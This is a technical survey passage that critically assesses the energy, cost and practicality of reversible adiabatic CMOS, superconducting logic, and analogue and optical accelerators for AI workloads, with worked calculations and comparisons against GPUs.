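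The capacitor array does no logic, so its losses must come mainly from the resonator, the driver and the wiring. The array lost 56% of the signal energy in each cycle and the adder lost 71%, so most of the adder's loss probably had little to do with its logic. Even perfect logic would hardly raise the recovery factor above 1.77 unless Vaire also improved the resonator and power distribution.

The baseline for the 30% figure is not entirely clear. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire compared the resonator's power loss with what a standard square-wave driver would lose. If both drove the same reversible adder, the comparison leaves out the extra transistors that reversible logic needs. For example, a reversible adder with twice the capacitance of an ordinary one and a recovery factor of 1.41 would use about 1.4 times as much energy as the ordinary adder.

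Before the results came in, Neal Anderson, a computer engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that a more demanding test would be for Vaire to beat a conventional chip that did the same computation with standard circuits and a standard clock. Science News describes the result in roughly these terms, but the published figures don't include the size or energy use of such a chip.

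All the measurements come from Vaire. Kahn reported that test kits were on their way to potential customers and academic laboratories, but none of the recipients seems to have published results. Two outside engineers commented on the chip for Science News without testing it. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops and has collaborated with Frank, said Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University found the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

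Earley told Clarke that a second chip would focus on the logic and aim for competitive power, performance and area. By late 2026 Vaire's website listed no results from a second chip, and further demonstrators had to follow, according to t3n's September article *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026). Vaire eventually aims to build an AI processor almost 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*.

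Ice River shows that a resonator and reversible logic can together recover energy on an ordinary CMOS chip at a fairly high speed. A 30% saving is about what TSMC promises from one new process node. The saving for a whole accelerator would be smaller. If logic uses 70% of the power, cutting logic power by 30% reduces the total by 21%.

### Frank's cost equation

Frank divides the cost of an operation into energy and hardware:

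> cost per operation = energy price × energy per operation + hardware price × element size × delay

The energy price includes cooling. The hardware price is the cost of a unit of circuit per unit of time, spread over the machine's useful life. The delay is how long an operation occupies its part of the circuit. Slower ramps use less energy but increase the delay.

Suppose that energy makes up 10% of the cost and hardware 90%. Running ten times slower cuts the energy per operation tenfold, but each operation occupies the hardware for ten times as long:

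> new cost = 0.1 ÷ 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.01 times the old cost

Slowing a circuit down by a factor of s saves money only if, before the slowdown, energy costs more than s times as much as hardware. For an H100 at its 2025 price, hardware costs about 15 times as much as four years of electricity. A tenfold slowdown would pay for itself only if hardware became more than 150 times cheaper relative to energy.

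The calculation changes if electricity is scarce rather than expensive. A chip that runs ten times slower and uses a tenth of the energy per operation draws a hundredth of the power. A site with a fixed power supply can then run 100 times as many chips, each at a tenth of the speed, and get ten times the throughput. Earley says in an interview with FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two slow chips match the throughput of one fast chip at half the power.

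A 100-megawatt site can power about 140,000 H100s, which cost $3.6 billion. Getting ten times the throughput from slow reversible chips would take 14 million chips, which would cost $364 billion at the H100's price. Ten conventional sites would provide the same throughput with $36 billion of chips and 900 megawatts of additional power. The reversible chips would therefore cost an extra $328 billion to save 900 megawatts, or over $360 per watt, far more than a power station costs per watt.

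But most of the H100's price covers memory, packaging and profit. If a large logic die costs $830 to make, as in the earlier example, 14 million of them would cost about $12 billion. They wouldn't each need a full set of memory chips, because total throughput rises only tenfold and ten slow dies could share the memory of one fast one. Reversible accelerators could therefore make sense at a power-limited site if the silicon sold for close to its manufacturing cost. Even this estimate assumes that a reversible die does as much work per clock cycle as a conventional die of the same size.

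Frank argues that conventional chips will eventually reach a minimum energy per operation, and therefore a minimum cost, while nothing obvious stops hardware from getting cheaper. Once hardware is cheap enough, the best design runs a lot of it slowly. He also worked out that, for the calculations least suited to reversible logic, and including the extra steps of a method like Bennett's, reducing the total cost by a factor of N requires leakage to fall by a factor of about N²·⁵⁶ and the cost of each device, spread over its lifetime, to fall by a factor of about N¹·⁵⁹.

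| Reduction in total cost | Reduction in leakage | Reduction in cost per device |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 360 times | about 39 times |
| 1,000 times | 47.8 million times | 59,000 times |

Frank calls the bottom row "ambitious but doable". Even the top row looks difficult, because the cost per transistor has almost stopped falling with each new node. Frank and Edwards also expect reversible CMOS to use the higher device densities of future nodes, so computing would still depend on miniaturisation.

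### The dispute over practicality

Researchers at MIT built working reversible chips in the 1990s, but they did not lead to a product. Kahn writes that such chips can lose part of their energy savings to extra components and longer wiring. Frank, who worked on the MIT project, replies that those systems lacked an essential part. He told Science News that Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy alone.

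His explanation is plausible, but Ice River doesn't fully settle the matter. Its recovery factors are above 1, so the resonator didn't use up all the savings. It is not yet known whether there would still be a saving compared with an optimised conventional circuit.

Speed was another problem for the early projects. Rodolfo Rosini, Vaire's chief executive, says many of them tried to compete with CPUs, which have to finish each step quickly before starting the next. AI calculations consist largely of multiplications that many slow circuits can do side by side. This is a convincing answer to the speed problem, but it means buying more circuits.

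Chip area is therefore the harder problem. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite, which Thornton says roughly doubles the number of transistors. In S2LAL, a design by Frank and his colleagues that avoids fixed losses, an AND gate needs 14 transistors and an OR gate 16. Producing an AND signal and its opposite takes one of each, or 30 transistors, compared with six in a conventional AND gate. DeBenedictis has found a way to produce the opposite signals only when the circuit needs them, which eliminates some of the extra transistors.

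Frank's main answer to the problem of area is to stack circuits. Heat can leave a machine only through its surface, so conventional logic gains little from extra layers if one layer already produces as much heat as the cooling can remove. An adiabatic layer's power falls with the square of its speed. With 100 layers, each can use a hundredth of the power and run at a tenth of the speed, so the stack does ten times as much work as a single layer at full speed. In general, throughput grows with the square root of the number of layers. Stacking saves floor space and shortens wires, but the buyer still has to pay for all 100 layers.

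Adiabatic circuits are also at a disadvantage in calculations where outputs rarely change. A conventional gate uses switching energy only when its output changes, but an adiabatic gate charges and discharges one of its two wires in every cycle. The adiabatic gate therefore saves energy only if its ramp takes longer than about 4 RC when the output changes in every cycle, or about 40 RC when it changes in one cycle out of ten. Control circuits are often idle, so they are much poorer candidates for adiabatic logic than the arithmetic circuits of a busy accelerator.

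Programming may be the easiest difficulty to avoid. Writing reversible software would mean giving up existing compilers and programs. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire plans to put the reversible steps inside the hardware and keep the chip's external interface conventional, so existing programs could run unchanged. The hardware would then have to uncompute or erase its intermediate results, and engineers would still have to design circuits that do this efficiently.

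### Design tools and the nearest uses

Designers of conventional chips describe what a circuit should do, and software chooses and arranges the gates. Designers of adiabatic circuits still do most of this by hand, and Quantum Zeitgeist describes the design of Ice River as semi-manual. An AI accelerator with tens of billions of transistors would be impossible to design this way.

Thornton's RENESIS, an open-source program from August 2026, automates part of the work. It takes the gate-by-gate description of an ordinary circuit and produces a reversible version for any of eight adiabatic circuit families. After each change, it checks that the circuit still computes the same function and rejects changes that would increase estimated energy use.

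Thornton tested optional improvement steps on 20 circuits that he had not used during development. The steps improved 15 of the 19 circuits for which he reports a comparison, and the median circuit used 9% less energy than the program's default version. This result measures progress within adiabatic design and doesn't show an advantage over conventional chips. The energy estimates also leave out losses from generating and distributing the clock, which were probably the largest losses in Ice River.

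Thornton suggests using adiabatic logic for repetitive tasks that keep the hardware busy, such as calculating checksums or looking up values in tables for always-on sensors. He doesn't expect general-purpose processors to use it. In an accelerator, adiabatic circuits could do the repetitive arithmetic while conventional circuits handle control.

Small battery-powered devices look like the nearest market because their energy is so expensive. A one-dollar coin cell holds about 2,400 joules, so its energy costs roughly 15,000 times as much as electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Frank's equation, a price that high can justify slower and larger circuits, and many sensors don't need to be fast. However, a sensor that is idle most of the time benefits less, because leakage continues and the resonator keeps using energy between calculations.

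AI accelerators are a more distant prospect. Vaire hopes to have production chips this decade, according to *Vaire Computing*, a promotional description from AI Infra Summit. Before that, it would have to improve its resonator, design far more complex logic and show an energy saving over the best conventional circuits at a cost buyers accept.

Very cold electronics could be another early use. Transistors leak far less at 4 kelvin, so adiabatic CMOS could run slowly there without losing its energy savings to leakage. Cooling a data centre to that temperature just to reduce leakage would use far too much energy. But circuits that control quantum processors have to work in the cold anyway, and each joule they save also avoids the much larger amount of energy needed to remove that joule as heat.

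## Superconducting computing

Adiabatic CMOS circuits save energy by switching slowly. Superconducting circuits use far smaller signals and can switch very fast, but they work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. Removing each joule of heat they release takes hundreds of joules of refrigeration energy.

### Josephson junctions and flux quanta

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. Niobium does this below about 9 kelvin, and engineers usually run niobium circuits at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. In this state, the electrons travel in pairs, which can tunnel through a layer of insulation about a nanometre thick. Two superconductors with such a layer between them form a Josephson junction, the switch of superconducting logic.

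The junction carries current without any voltage across it up to a critical current, I꜀, above which a voltage appears. The critical current depends exponentially on the thickness of the insulation, so a variation of 0.1 nm can change it by a few percent, according to Dataweek's *Material challenges for superconducting quantum chips* (2026).

A superconducting loop can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of the flux quantum:

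> Φ₀ = h ÷ 2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds

where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. A current circulating in the loop keeps the flux in place, and it flows indefinitely without a power supply. A loop that contains one flux quantum can therefore stand for a 1 and an empty loop for a 0.

To write a 1, the circuit briefly raises the current through a junction in the loop above I꜀. One flux quantum slips through the junction into the loop. As it does, the junction emits a voltage pulse, and then the voltage returns to zero. The pulse's height multiplied by its duration always equals Φ₀, for example 1 millivolt for 2 picoseconds. The pulse travels along a superconducting wire and can switch the next junction.

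A current of about I꜀ flows during the pulse, so for a critical current of 100 microamps

> energy per switch ≈ I꜀ × Φ₀ = 10⁻⁴ A × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J

That is 150 to 250 times less than the 30–50 attojoules of a modern transistor.

Making the junction smaller saves no energy unless its critical current falls too. The current can fall somewhat before thermal noise causes errors, because the switching energy of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J is about 3,700 kT at 4 kelvin. But to hold a flux quantum, a loop needs an inductance of roughly Φ₀ ÷ I꜀, which is 20 picohenries at 100 microamps. Halving the current doubles the required inductance, which usually means a longer wire and a larger circuit.

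### The energy cost of cooling

Even an ideal refrigerator has to do work to move heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin:

> work per joule of heat removed = (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules

Real cooling plants need several hundred joules or more to remove one joule of heat. In his *Scaling Path* talk, Frank allows a factor of 1,000 for large systems, which he calls conservative.

| Refrigerator | Joules of work per joule removed | Energy per junction switch |
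|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 74 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |
| Good plant (assumed) | 400 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |
| Frank's allowance | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |

With a real refrigerator, a junction therefore uses more energy per switch than a bare transistor. The comparison is better for the junction if it includes the wires and other transistors that a CMOS signal has to drive. In an earlier talk, Frank estimated that a typical logic signal would have an energy of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ J at the end of the industry's roadmap, which is 4 to 10 times the energy of a junction switch with real cooling. However, a superconducting gate needs several junctions.

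A better test is the energy needed for a whole multiplication. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from the research centre imec in which a 16-bit multiply-add unit takes about 8,000 junctions. If each junction switches once per operation at 100 microamps, the unit releases 0.0017 picojoules of heat. Removing that heat takes 0.7 picojoules at a cooling factor of 400 and 1.7 picojoules at 1,000. An H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for the same operation, but that figure covers the whole chip, not just the multiply-add unit.

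The imec team is somewhat more optimistic and expects superconducting circuits to run about 20 times as fast as CMOS with a hundredth of the on-chip power, so each operation would release 2,000 times less heat. The same cooling factors would reduce that advantage to between twofold and fivefold. Pulse logic at 4 kelvin might therefore save a useful amount of energy, but far less than the efficiency of a single junction would suggest.

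Cooling also doesn't get a computer around the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but an ideal refrigerator uses exactly as much energy as this saves. As Frank points out more generally, the limit depends on the temperature of the surroundings that finally absorb the heat.

### Single-flux-quantum logic

In single-flux-quantum (SFQ) logic, a pulse during a clock period means 1 and no pulse means 0. Since a missing pulse carries information, most gates need a clock signal to mark the end of the period and trigger an output.

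The switches are fast. Researchers had demonstrated SFQ circuits at 100 GHz by 2010, in work cited by *Adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron with delay-line clocking* (2021). Imec assumes 30 GHz for its AI processor, compared with 2 GHz for CMOS.

The original version, RSFQ, gets a steady current through resistors, which waste energy even when nothing switches. The formula I꜀ × Φ₀ leaves this loss out. Later families use an alternating current, which avoids the resistors but makes signal timing harder to check and design harder to automate.

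### Flux parametrons

The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) stores a bit in the direction of a current rather than in a pulse. Its energy is like a valley with a ball at the bottom. A slowly rising clock current raises a ridge that splits the valley in two. A small input current tilts the valley, so the ball ends up on the left for a 0 or on the right for a 1. When the clock current falls again, most of the energy flows back to the clock, as in adiabatic CMOS.

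An experiment measured 10⁻²⁰ J per switch at 5 GHz, or about 180 kT at 4 kelvin, according to *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018). Multiplying by Frank's factor of 1,000 for cooling gives 10 attojoules, which is still less than a bare transistor uses. *Microwave-multiplexed qubit controller using adiabatic superconductor logic* (2023) cites a later result of 24 kT per junction, or about 1.4 attojoules with the same cooling factor.

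Simulations show much smaller losses. Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa (2019) report in *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* that their earlier numerical studies found switching energies below 1 kT. Such small losses are hard to verify because the clock signal comes from a room-temperature generator and loses energy in the wiring on its way to the cold circuit (*Ring Oscillators for Clocking Reversible Superconducting Circuits and Fabrication Process Benchmarking*, 2017).

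Ordinary AQFP gates discard information. When one input to a gate differs from the majority, the gate acts back on the circuit that supplied that input and leaves it in the higher of its two energy states. The circuit later drops to the lower state and releases much more energy than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. The reversible quantum flux parametron (RQFP), developed at Yokohama National University, keeps enough outputs to avoid this. Researchers there have built RQFP chips and confirmed that they compute correctly, but the energy figure of less than kT ln 2 at about 10 MHz comes from simulation.

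| Logic | Clock | Energy per switch at 4 K | With cooling factor of 1,000 | Evidence for the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFQ | 30 GHz in imec's design | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | formula, for 100 µA |
| AQFP | 5 GHz | 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁷ J | measured |
| RQFP | about 10 MHz | below 4 × 10⁻²³ J | below 4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | simulated |

*Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) models a compromise between ordinary and reversible gates. Each gate gets copies of its inputs, and a special circuit then erases the copies, dissipating close to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 for each. Realistic variation between devices on a chip would raise the energy to about seven times that limit. The slow clock and long delays would also limit the design to about a thousandth as many operations per second per unit of chip area as SFQ logic. Quentin Herr, then at imec, sees a possible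 use in circuits that control superconducting qubits.

Other researchers are trying to escape the trade-off between speed and energy. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) simulates two coupled flux parametrons whose state swings across the energy landscape instead of settling at every step. This made a NAND gate faster and more reliable with no extra energy. The paper's slower method needed about 54 kT on average for its basic operation, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.35 kT. Frank and his colleagues at Sandia designed reversible circuits without a power clock, in which a moving flux quantum supplies the energy for each operation and keeps most of it. Their first memory cell worked in simulation, and they had a version manufactured.

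Some published efficiency claims for AQFP logic are far larger than its switching energy suggests. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) describes a comparison in which an AQFP design for a simple number-theory problem was about ten million times as energy-efficient as a CMOS design, including cooling. The measured energies support a factor of a few hundred per signal at most. The CMOS version ran on an FPGA, a chip whose wiring users can reprogram and which is much less efficient than a dedicated circuit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AQFP would compare with AI accelerators.

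### Density, memory and wiring

Superconducting chips hold very few devices. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) cites a working digital chip with 72,800 devices, while NVIDIA's B200 has 208 billion transistors. Part of the reason is the material, niobium. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* (2023) explains that niobium loses some of its superconducting quality as manufacturers add layers. Niobium also tolerates processing temperatures of only about 200 °C.

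The imec team replaced niobium with niobium titanium nitride, which withstands 420 °C and works in wires as narrow as 50 nm. The team is aiming for 4 million junctions per square millimetre, compared with about 170 million transistors at the 5 nm node. Even at 30 GHz, such a chip could perform about a third as many switching events per second as 5 nm CMOS at 2 GHz in the same area. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes circuits without the bulky inductors to increase density a hundredfold.

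Memory is a more serious problem. The memory cell in imec's design has eight junctions and covers 1.86 µm², almost 90 times the area of a 5 nm SRAM cell. Memory built from these cells would store 4 megabytes per square centimetre, 600 times as much as older superconducting memory, but a gigabyte would cover 250 square centimetres, about a third of a standard silicon wafer.

The imec designers therefore keep most data in ordinary DRAM at 77 kelvin, where cooling takes much less energy. But every wire between the memory and the processors conducts heat into the coldest part of the machine. The circuits there use signals of about 1 millivolt, several hundred times smaller than CMOS signals, and send data at 30 gigabits per second per wire. The planned link to the DRAM runs at 1 gigabit per second per wire, so it needs tens of thousands of wires and has to convert both voltages and speeds.

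Designers also lack mature software. Commercial tools are built for signals that are steady voltages, and they can't balance the arrival times of pulses. In imec's pulse-conserving logic, each signal has two wires, one for its value and one for the opposite. Inverting a signal then means swapping the wires, which takes no time. Kundu and colleagues report that this design lets them use commercial tools with small modifications.

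### IBM and the US government programmes

IBM worked on a Josephson computer from the 1960s until 1983. The design used an older kind of logic in which a junction stayed switched on until the power supply reset it, which limited the clock to around a gigahertz. The engineers made working logic circuits but struggled to build fast enough memory. By then, silicon chips had improved so much that the design's remaining advantage over them no longer justified the project.

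SFQ logic, which researchers in Moscow proposed in 1985, removed that speed limit. In the late 1990s, US agencies funded a design study for a supercomputer that would use SFQ processors to reach 10¹⁵ operations per second. The work produced prototype chips but no computer, and a machine built from conventional processors reached that speed in 2008.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called Cryogenic Computing Complexity in 2014 to develop energy-efficient logic and cold memory, and later funded design software. These fixed-term programmes advanced the manufacturing and design of superconducting circuits, but they did not lead to a large computer, and dense cold memory remained unsolved.

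### imec's AI processor

The imec team has made and measured wires, junctions and capacitors for its planned AI computer, but has only modeled the rest. In the model, 64 processors at 4 kelvin share 2 terabytes of DRAM at 77 kelvin. Each processor is a stack of chips with a peak of 2.45 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

According to the model, this machine would train three GPT-type language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s. Kundu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to faster data movement. But they assume each processor can read 16 terabytes per second from memory, which is 34 times what their baseline link provides and almost five times the H100's memory bandwidth. At 1 gigabit per second per wire, the machine would need about 8 million wires, unless memory inside the cold part could serve most of the requests. The paper doesn't break down the machine's power use, so we can't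 infer its energy use from the speedup.

The published design also has some inconsistent numbers. It lists 400,000 multiply-add units, which would need 3.2 billion junctions, but at the planned density the chip has room for only 580 million. A figure of 40,000 to 50,000 units would fit both the chip's area and its peak speed, so 400,000 is probably a mistake. The link's 20,000 wires towards the processors would carry 2.5 terabytes per second, an eighth of the stated 20, which suggests that someone confused bits with bytes.

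Even if the 64-processor machine worked as modelled, with each processor performing about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would need roughly three to seven years to repeat GPT-4's training, which took an estimated 1–2 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Snowcap

Quentin Herr and Anna Herr, who worked on superconducting chips at Northrop Grumman and imec, helped found the startup Snowcap Compute. It raised $23 million in June 2025, and former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger joined its board. Snowcap claims that its chips will deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of 2025, counting the power used for cooling, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Former CEO of Intel joins Snowcap Compute as company raises $23 million*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company plans to use existing factories and standard 300 mm wafers.

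The 25-fold gain looks difficult to reach on arithmetic alone. With a cooling factor of 400 and currents of 100 microamps, beating the H100's peak efficiency 25-fold would leave enough energy for about 700 junction switches per multiply-add, but the unit in imec's design has 8,000 junctions. Snowcap could use lower currents or circuits in which few junctions switch at a time. The reports don't name a benchmark, so the figure might also refer to tasks on which GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data.

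Snowcap planned its first chip for the end of 2026 and described it as basic, with complete systems to follow later. The company doesn't appear to have announced the chip yet. Even with a working chip, training a large model would require dense memory, links between many chips and a cooling plant. A basic chip wouldn't test any of these at scale.

### Great Sky

Great Sky has a working chip, but it is a different kind of machine, an analogue neural network built from superconducting circuits that communicate with light. The company grew out of research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026), it raised $14 million and planned to start delivering chips in 2026.

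In October 2026, Great Sky and three research institutions announced that Great Sky's largest chip so far had run three tasks for controlling fusion reactors. In two of them, the chip classified anomalies and predicted disruptions of the hot plasma, using recorded data from DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego. In the third, it predicted another kind of instability from simulated data. It kept up with a million samples per second, Business News This Week reports.

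This is a real demonstration on useful data, but it doesn't show an advantage over silicon. At that rate, a conventional 2 GHz chip has 2,000 clock cycles to process each sample, and the announcements include no side-by-side comparison. The team is still preparing a paper, according to ExecutiveGov. A chip with a network ten times as large should follow in December or early 2027, and the team plans to install it at DIII-D later in 2027.

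Great Sky's *Intelligence requires its own hardware* also advertises video processing at 60 million frames per second, compared with 30 for "today's best AI hardware". This factor of two million is not a useful comparison of the hardware, because 30 frames per second is a normal speed for playing a video and a GPU can process many more.

Great Sky has made the most progress toward working hardware of the three efforts, but it is probably the furthest from training a large language model. Its chips run small networks on fast streams of sensor data, and the company hasn't shown how they would store hundreds of billions of weights or run existing AI software.

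### Speed on serial work

Many AI calculations can run in parallel, so buyers can get more speed by adding chips and mainly care about cost. To compete on cost, superconducting logic would have to make up for its refrigerators, sparse circuits and small memories with a modest saving in energy. Its speed is more valuable when each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, because extra chips can't run those steps at the same time.

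Language models generate text one token after another. Training is also sequential, since each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. Developers can process more data in each update and spread the work over more GPUs, but beyond some point this barely reduces the number of updates needed. A machine that completed each update five times as fast would finish the same run in a fifth of the time, even if every operation cost as much as before.

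Superconducting machines have two advantages here besides their clock speed. Pulses travel along superconducting wires at a good fraction of the speed of light and hardly fade. The circuits also release so little heat that engineers can pack many chips into a small volume, which shortens the distances the pulses travel. Michael Lafferty, Snowcap's chief executive, also puts performance first. "Power (efficiency) is nice, but performance sells," he told Reuters in the article that BNN Bloomberg carried.

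The gain for serial work would be smaller than the ratio of clock speeds. A 30 GHz chip has 15 times as many clock cycles per second as a 2 GHz chip, but an SFQ signal may get through only one gate per cycle, while a CMOS signal passes through a chain of gates. If an addition took ten cycles instead of one, the superconducting chip would finish it only 1.5 times as fast. Reading from DRAM would still take about 30 nanoseconds in imec's design, or 900 cycles, so calculations whose data fit in the small memory at 4 kelvin would speed up the most.

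## Analogue, optical, probabilistic and quantum hardware

Most reversible and superconducting designs still calculate with bits. Other exotic hardware uses a physical process for part of the calculation. For example, electric currents add up when their wires meet. Each process speeds up one kind of operation, so digital circuits have to do the rest, and moving signals between the two takes energy.

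### Multiplying inside a memory array

Matrix products make up nearly all of a language model's arithmetic. To get each output, a chip multiplies a list of inputs by a list of weights and adds up the results. An analogue memory array does this with two laws of electricity:

1. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, G, which measures how easily current flows through the cell.
2. The chip applies each input to a row of cells as a voltage, V. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is G × V.
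3. All the cells in a column share a wire. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current in that wire is the sum of the currents from its cells.

> column current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

All the columns work at once, so an array of 512 × 512 cells does 262,144 multiply-adds in one step. The weights stay in the array, which saves the energy of reading them from memory. Conductances can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between two cells' conductances.

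*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) lists the work that digital circuits still have to do. If a matrix is larger than one array, digital logic adds up the partial results. The first and last layers of a model usually stay digital too, as do the matrix products in attention, because both matrices in those products depend on the text and keep changing.

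In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) designed an array for computing attention, using cells that store charge on a capacitor and can be rewritten quickly. In simulation, a model adapted to these circuits did about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The reported energy saving over a GPU is up to four orders of magnitude in the abstract and up to five in the main text, but both figures cover only attention.

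### The cost of conversion

A digital-to-analogue converter turns each input into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns each column current back into a number. An array with n rows and n columns needs 2n conversions for n² multiply-adds. That is one conversion for every four multiply-adds if n is 8, but only one for every 256 if n is 512.

Larger arrays therefore do more arithmetic per conversion, but their outputs are harder to read precisely. An exact sum of 512 products of an 8-bit input and a 4-bit weight takes 21 bits (8 + 4 + 9). A converter that precise would be too large and use too much energy. Karfakis and Gupta studied converters with 4 to 8 bits, which round off small differences and cap sums that exceed their range.

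Random noise also makes high precision hard to achieve on analogue chips. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise, which takes four times as many measurements if the noise is reduced by averaging. Four extra bits would take 256 times as many. The trend towards shorter number formats therefore helps analogue chips, although it makes digital multiplication more efficient too.

The memory cells also add errors, because their conductances never exactly match the intended values and drift over time. Karfakis and Gupta simulated arrays with 6-bit converters as they would behave one day after programming, and found that the average benchmark score of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. Mixing the weights and inputs mathematically, so that no value was much larger than the others, raised the score to 72.2% without retraining. Digital circuits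 then have to undo the mixing, which takes some extra additions.

### IBM and Micron's flash-memory chip

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., November 2026) reports measurements from a chip that IBM and Micron built by bonding a logic die to 3D flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. Each weight takes four flash cells and has one of 16 conductance levels. The chip holds about 24 million weights at a density of 4.8 million per square millimetre, 12 times that of the best earlier chip in the paper's comparison.

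The researchers tested it with an 11-million-weight network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The network was right 95.96% of the time, compared with 96.39% in software. On a harder test with 100 classes, accuracy was 76.57%, compared with 79.8% in software.

The chip performed up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and a precision equivalent to 3-bit weights. That is well below NVIDIA's Rubin, which peaks at 15 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, even though the IBM and Micron figure covers only the array with its converters and control circuits. Software on another computer did everything except the matrix products, so there is no energy figure for the whole system. The logic die uses an old 14 nm process and contains circuits that a product wouldn't need, so there is room for improvement.

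The flash cells cover only about 0.25 mm², while the converters and other circuits take up 5 mm². Smaller memory cells would therefore save little area until the circuits around them shrink. At the present density, a trillion weights would fill almost three wafers.

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes how IBM's researchers ran a larger model, a speech model with 45 million weights, across five earlier chips in 2023. Those chips also lacked the digital processors and SRAM that a finished product would need.

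### Computing with light

In one common optical design, the brightness of a light beam represents an input. The beam enters a modulator that transmits a fraction of the light, and this fraction represents the weight. The brightness of the output is proportional to the product of the input and the weight. A photodetector adds the light from several beams and turns the total into a current. The light doesn't have to charge any wires, so the multiplication itself is fast and takes little energy.

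Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built a complete system of this kind with nine inputs and three outputs, described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. The system recognised handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy, using a network of about 20,000 weights. With about 210,000 weights, its accuracy was 72.0% on 400 pictures from the same ten-class test that IBM and Micron used.

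Optical circuits did 97.5% of the operations in the smaller network and 99% in the larger one, but converters and amplifiers used most of the energy. At a projected 2.5 watts, the whole prototype performs 0.022 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA's H200 performs about 2.8 trillion at 8 bits, not counting multiplications it skips, so it is roughly 130 times as efficient. To get the accuracies above, the researchers averaged four measurements of each product, which cuts throughput to about a quarter.

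Loading new weights is also very slow. The array holds 27 weights and takes 62 milliseconds to reprogram, so loading the larger network once would take at least eight minutes. Most of that delay comes from the control electronics, which engineers could speed up. A larger array would also need fewer conversions per multiply-add than this one, which needs 12 for every 27.

The American company Lightmatter built a processor with four 128 × 128 arrays. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor ran unmodified models, including the language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 0.82 trillion operations per joule, or about 60% of the H100's peak efficiency.

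Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, writes that Lightmatter's chip and one from the company Lightelligence match electronic chips in raw performance. But an H100, a leading GPU, is about 15 times as fast as Lightmatter's chip. Lightelligence's chip compares better on delay. It solves one type of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, which Dumé reports is 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems.

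*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine designed to avoid most conversions between analogue and digital signals. Light does the matrix multiplication and analogue electronics do the other steps. The signal goes round this loop once every 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts it to digital form only after it settles.

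This works for networks designed to settle on an answer. The machine holds only 256 weights, though the researchers reached 4,096 by running 16 small networks in turn. When the 256-weight version classifies handwritten digits, a digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduces each image to 16 numbers. The loop settles within about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled the output for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

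Unlike optical processors, optical links between ordinary chips carry digital data and do no arithmetic, so the limited precision of analogue signals matters much less. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies pursuing optical computing have found their nearest market in communication. Lightmatter now concentrates on connecting chips.

### What the energy figures count

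Published efficiencies for analogue and optical hardware differ by a factor of more than 20,000, partly because they cover different things. *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks*, for example, reports 4.4 femtojoules per operation for an optical device that cleans up distorted signals, but that figure includes only the processing unit.

| Hardware | Trillion operations per joule | What the figure covers |
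|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 0.022 | whole prototype, with projected power |
| Lightmatter | 0.82 | processor, electrical and optical power |
| H100 at 16 bits | 1.4 | whole GPU, at its peak |
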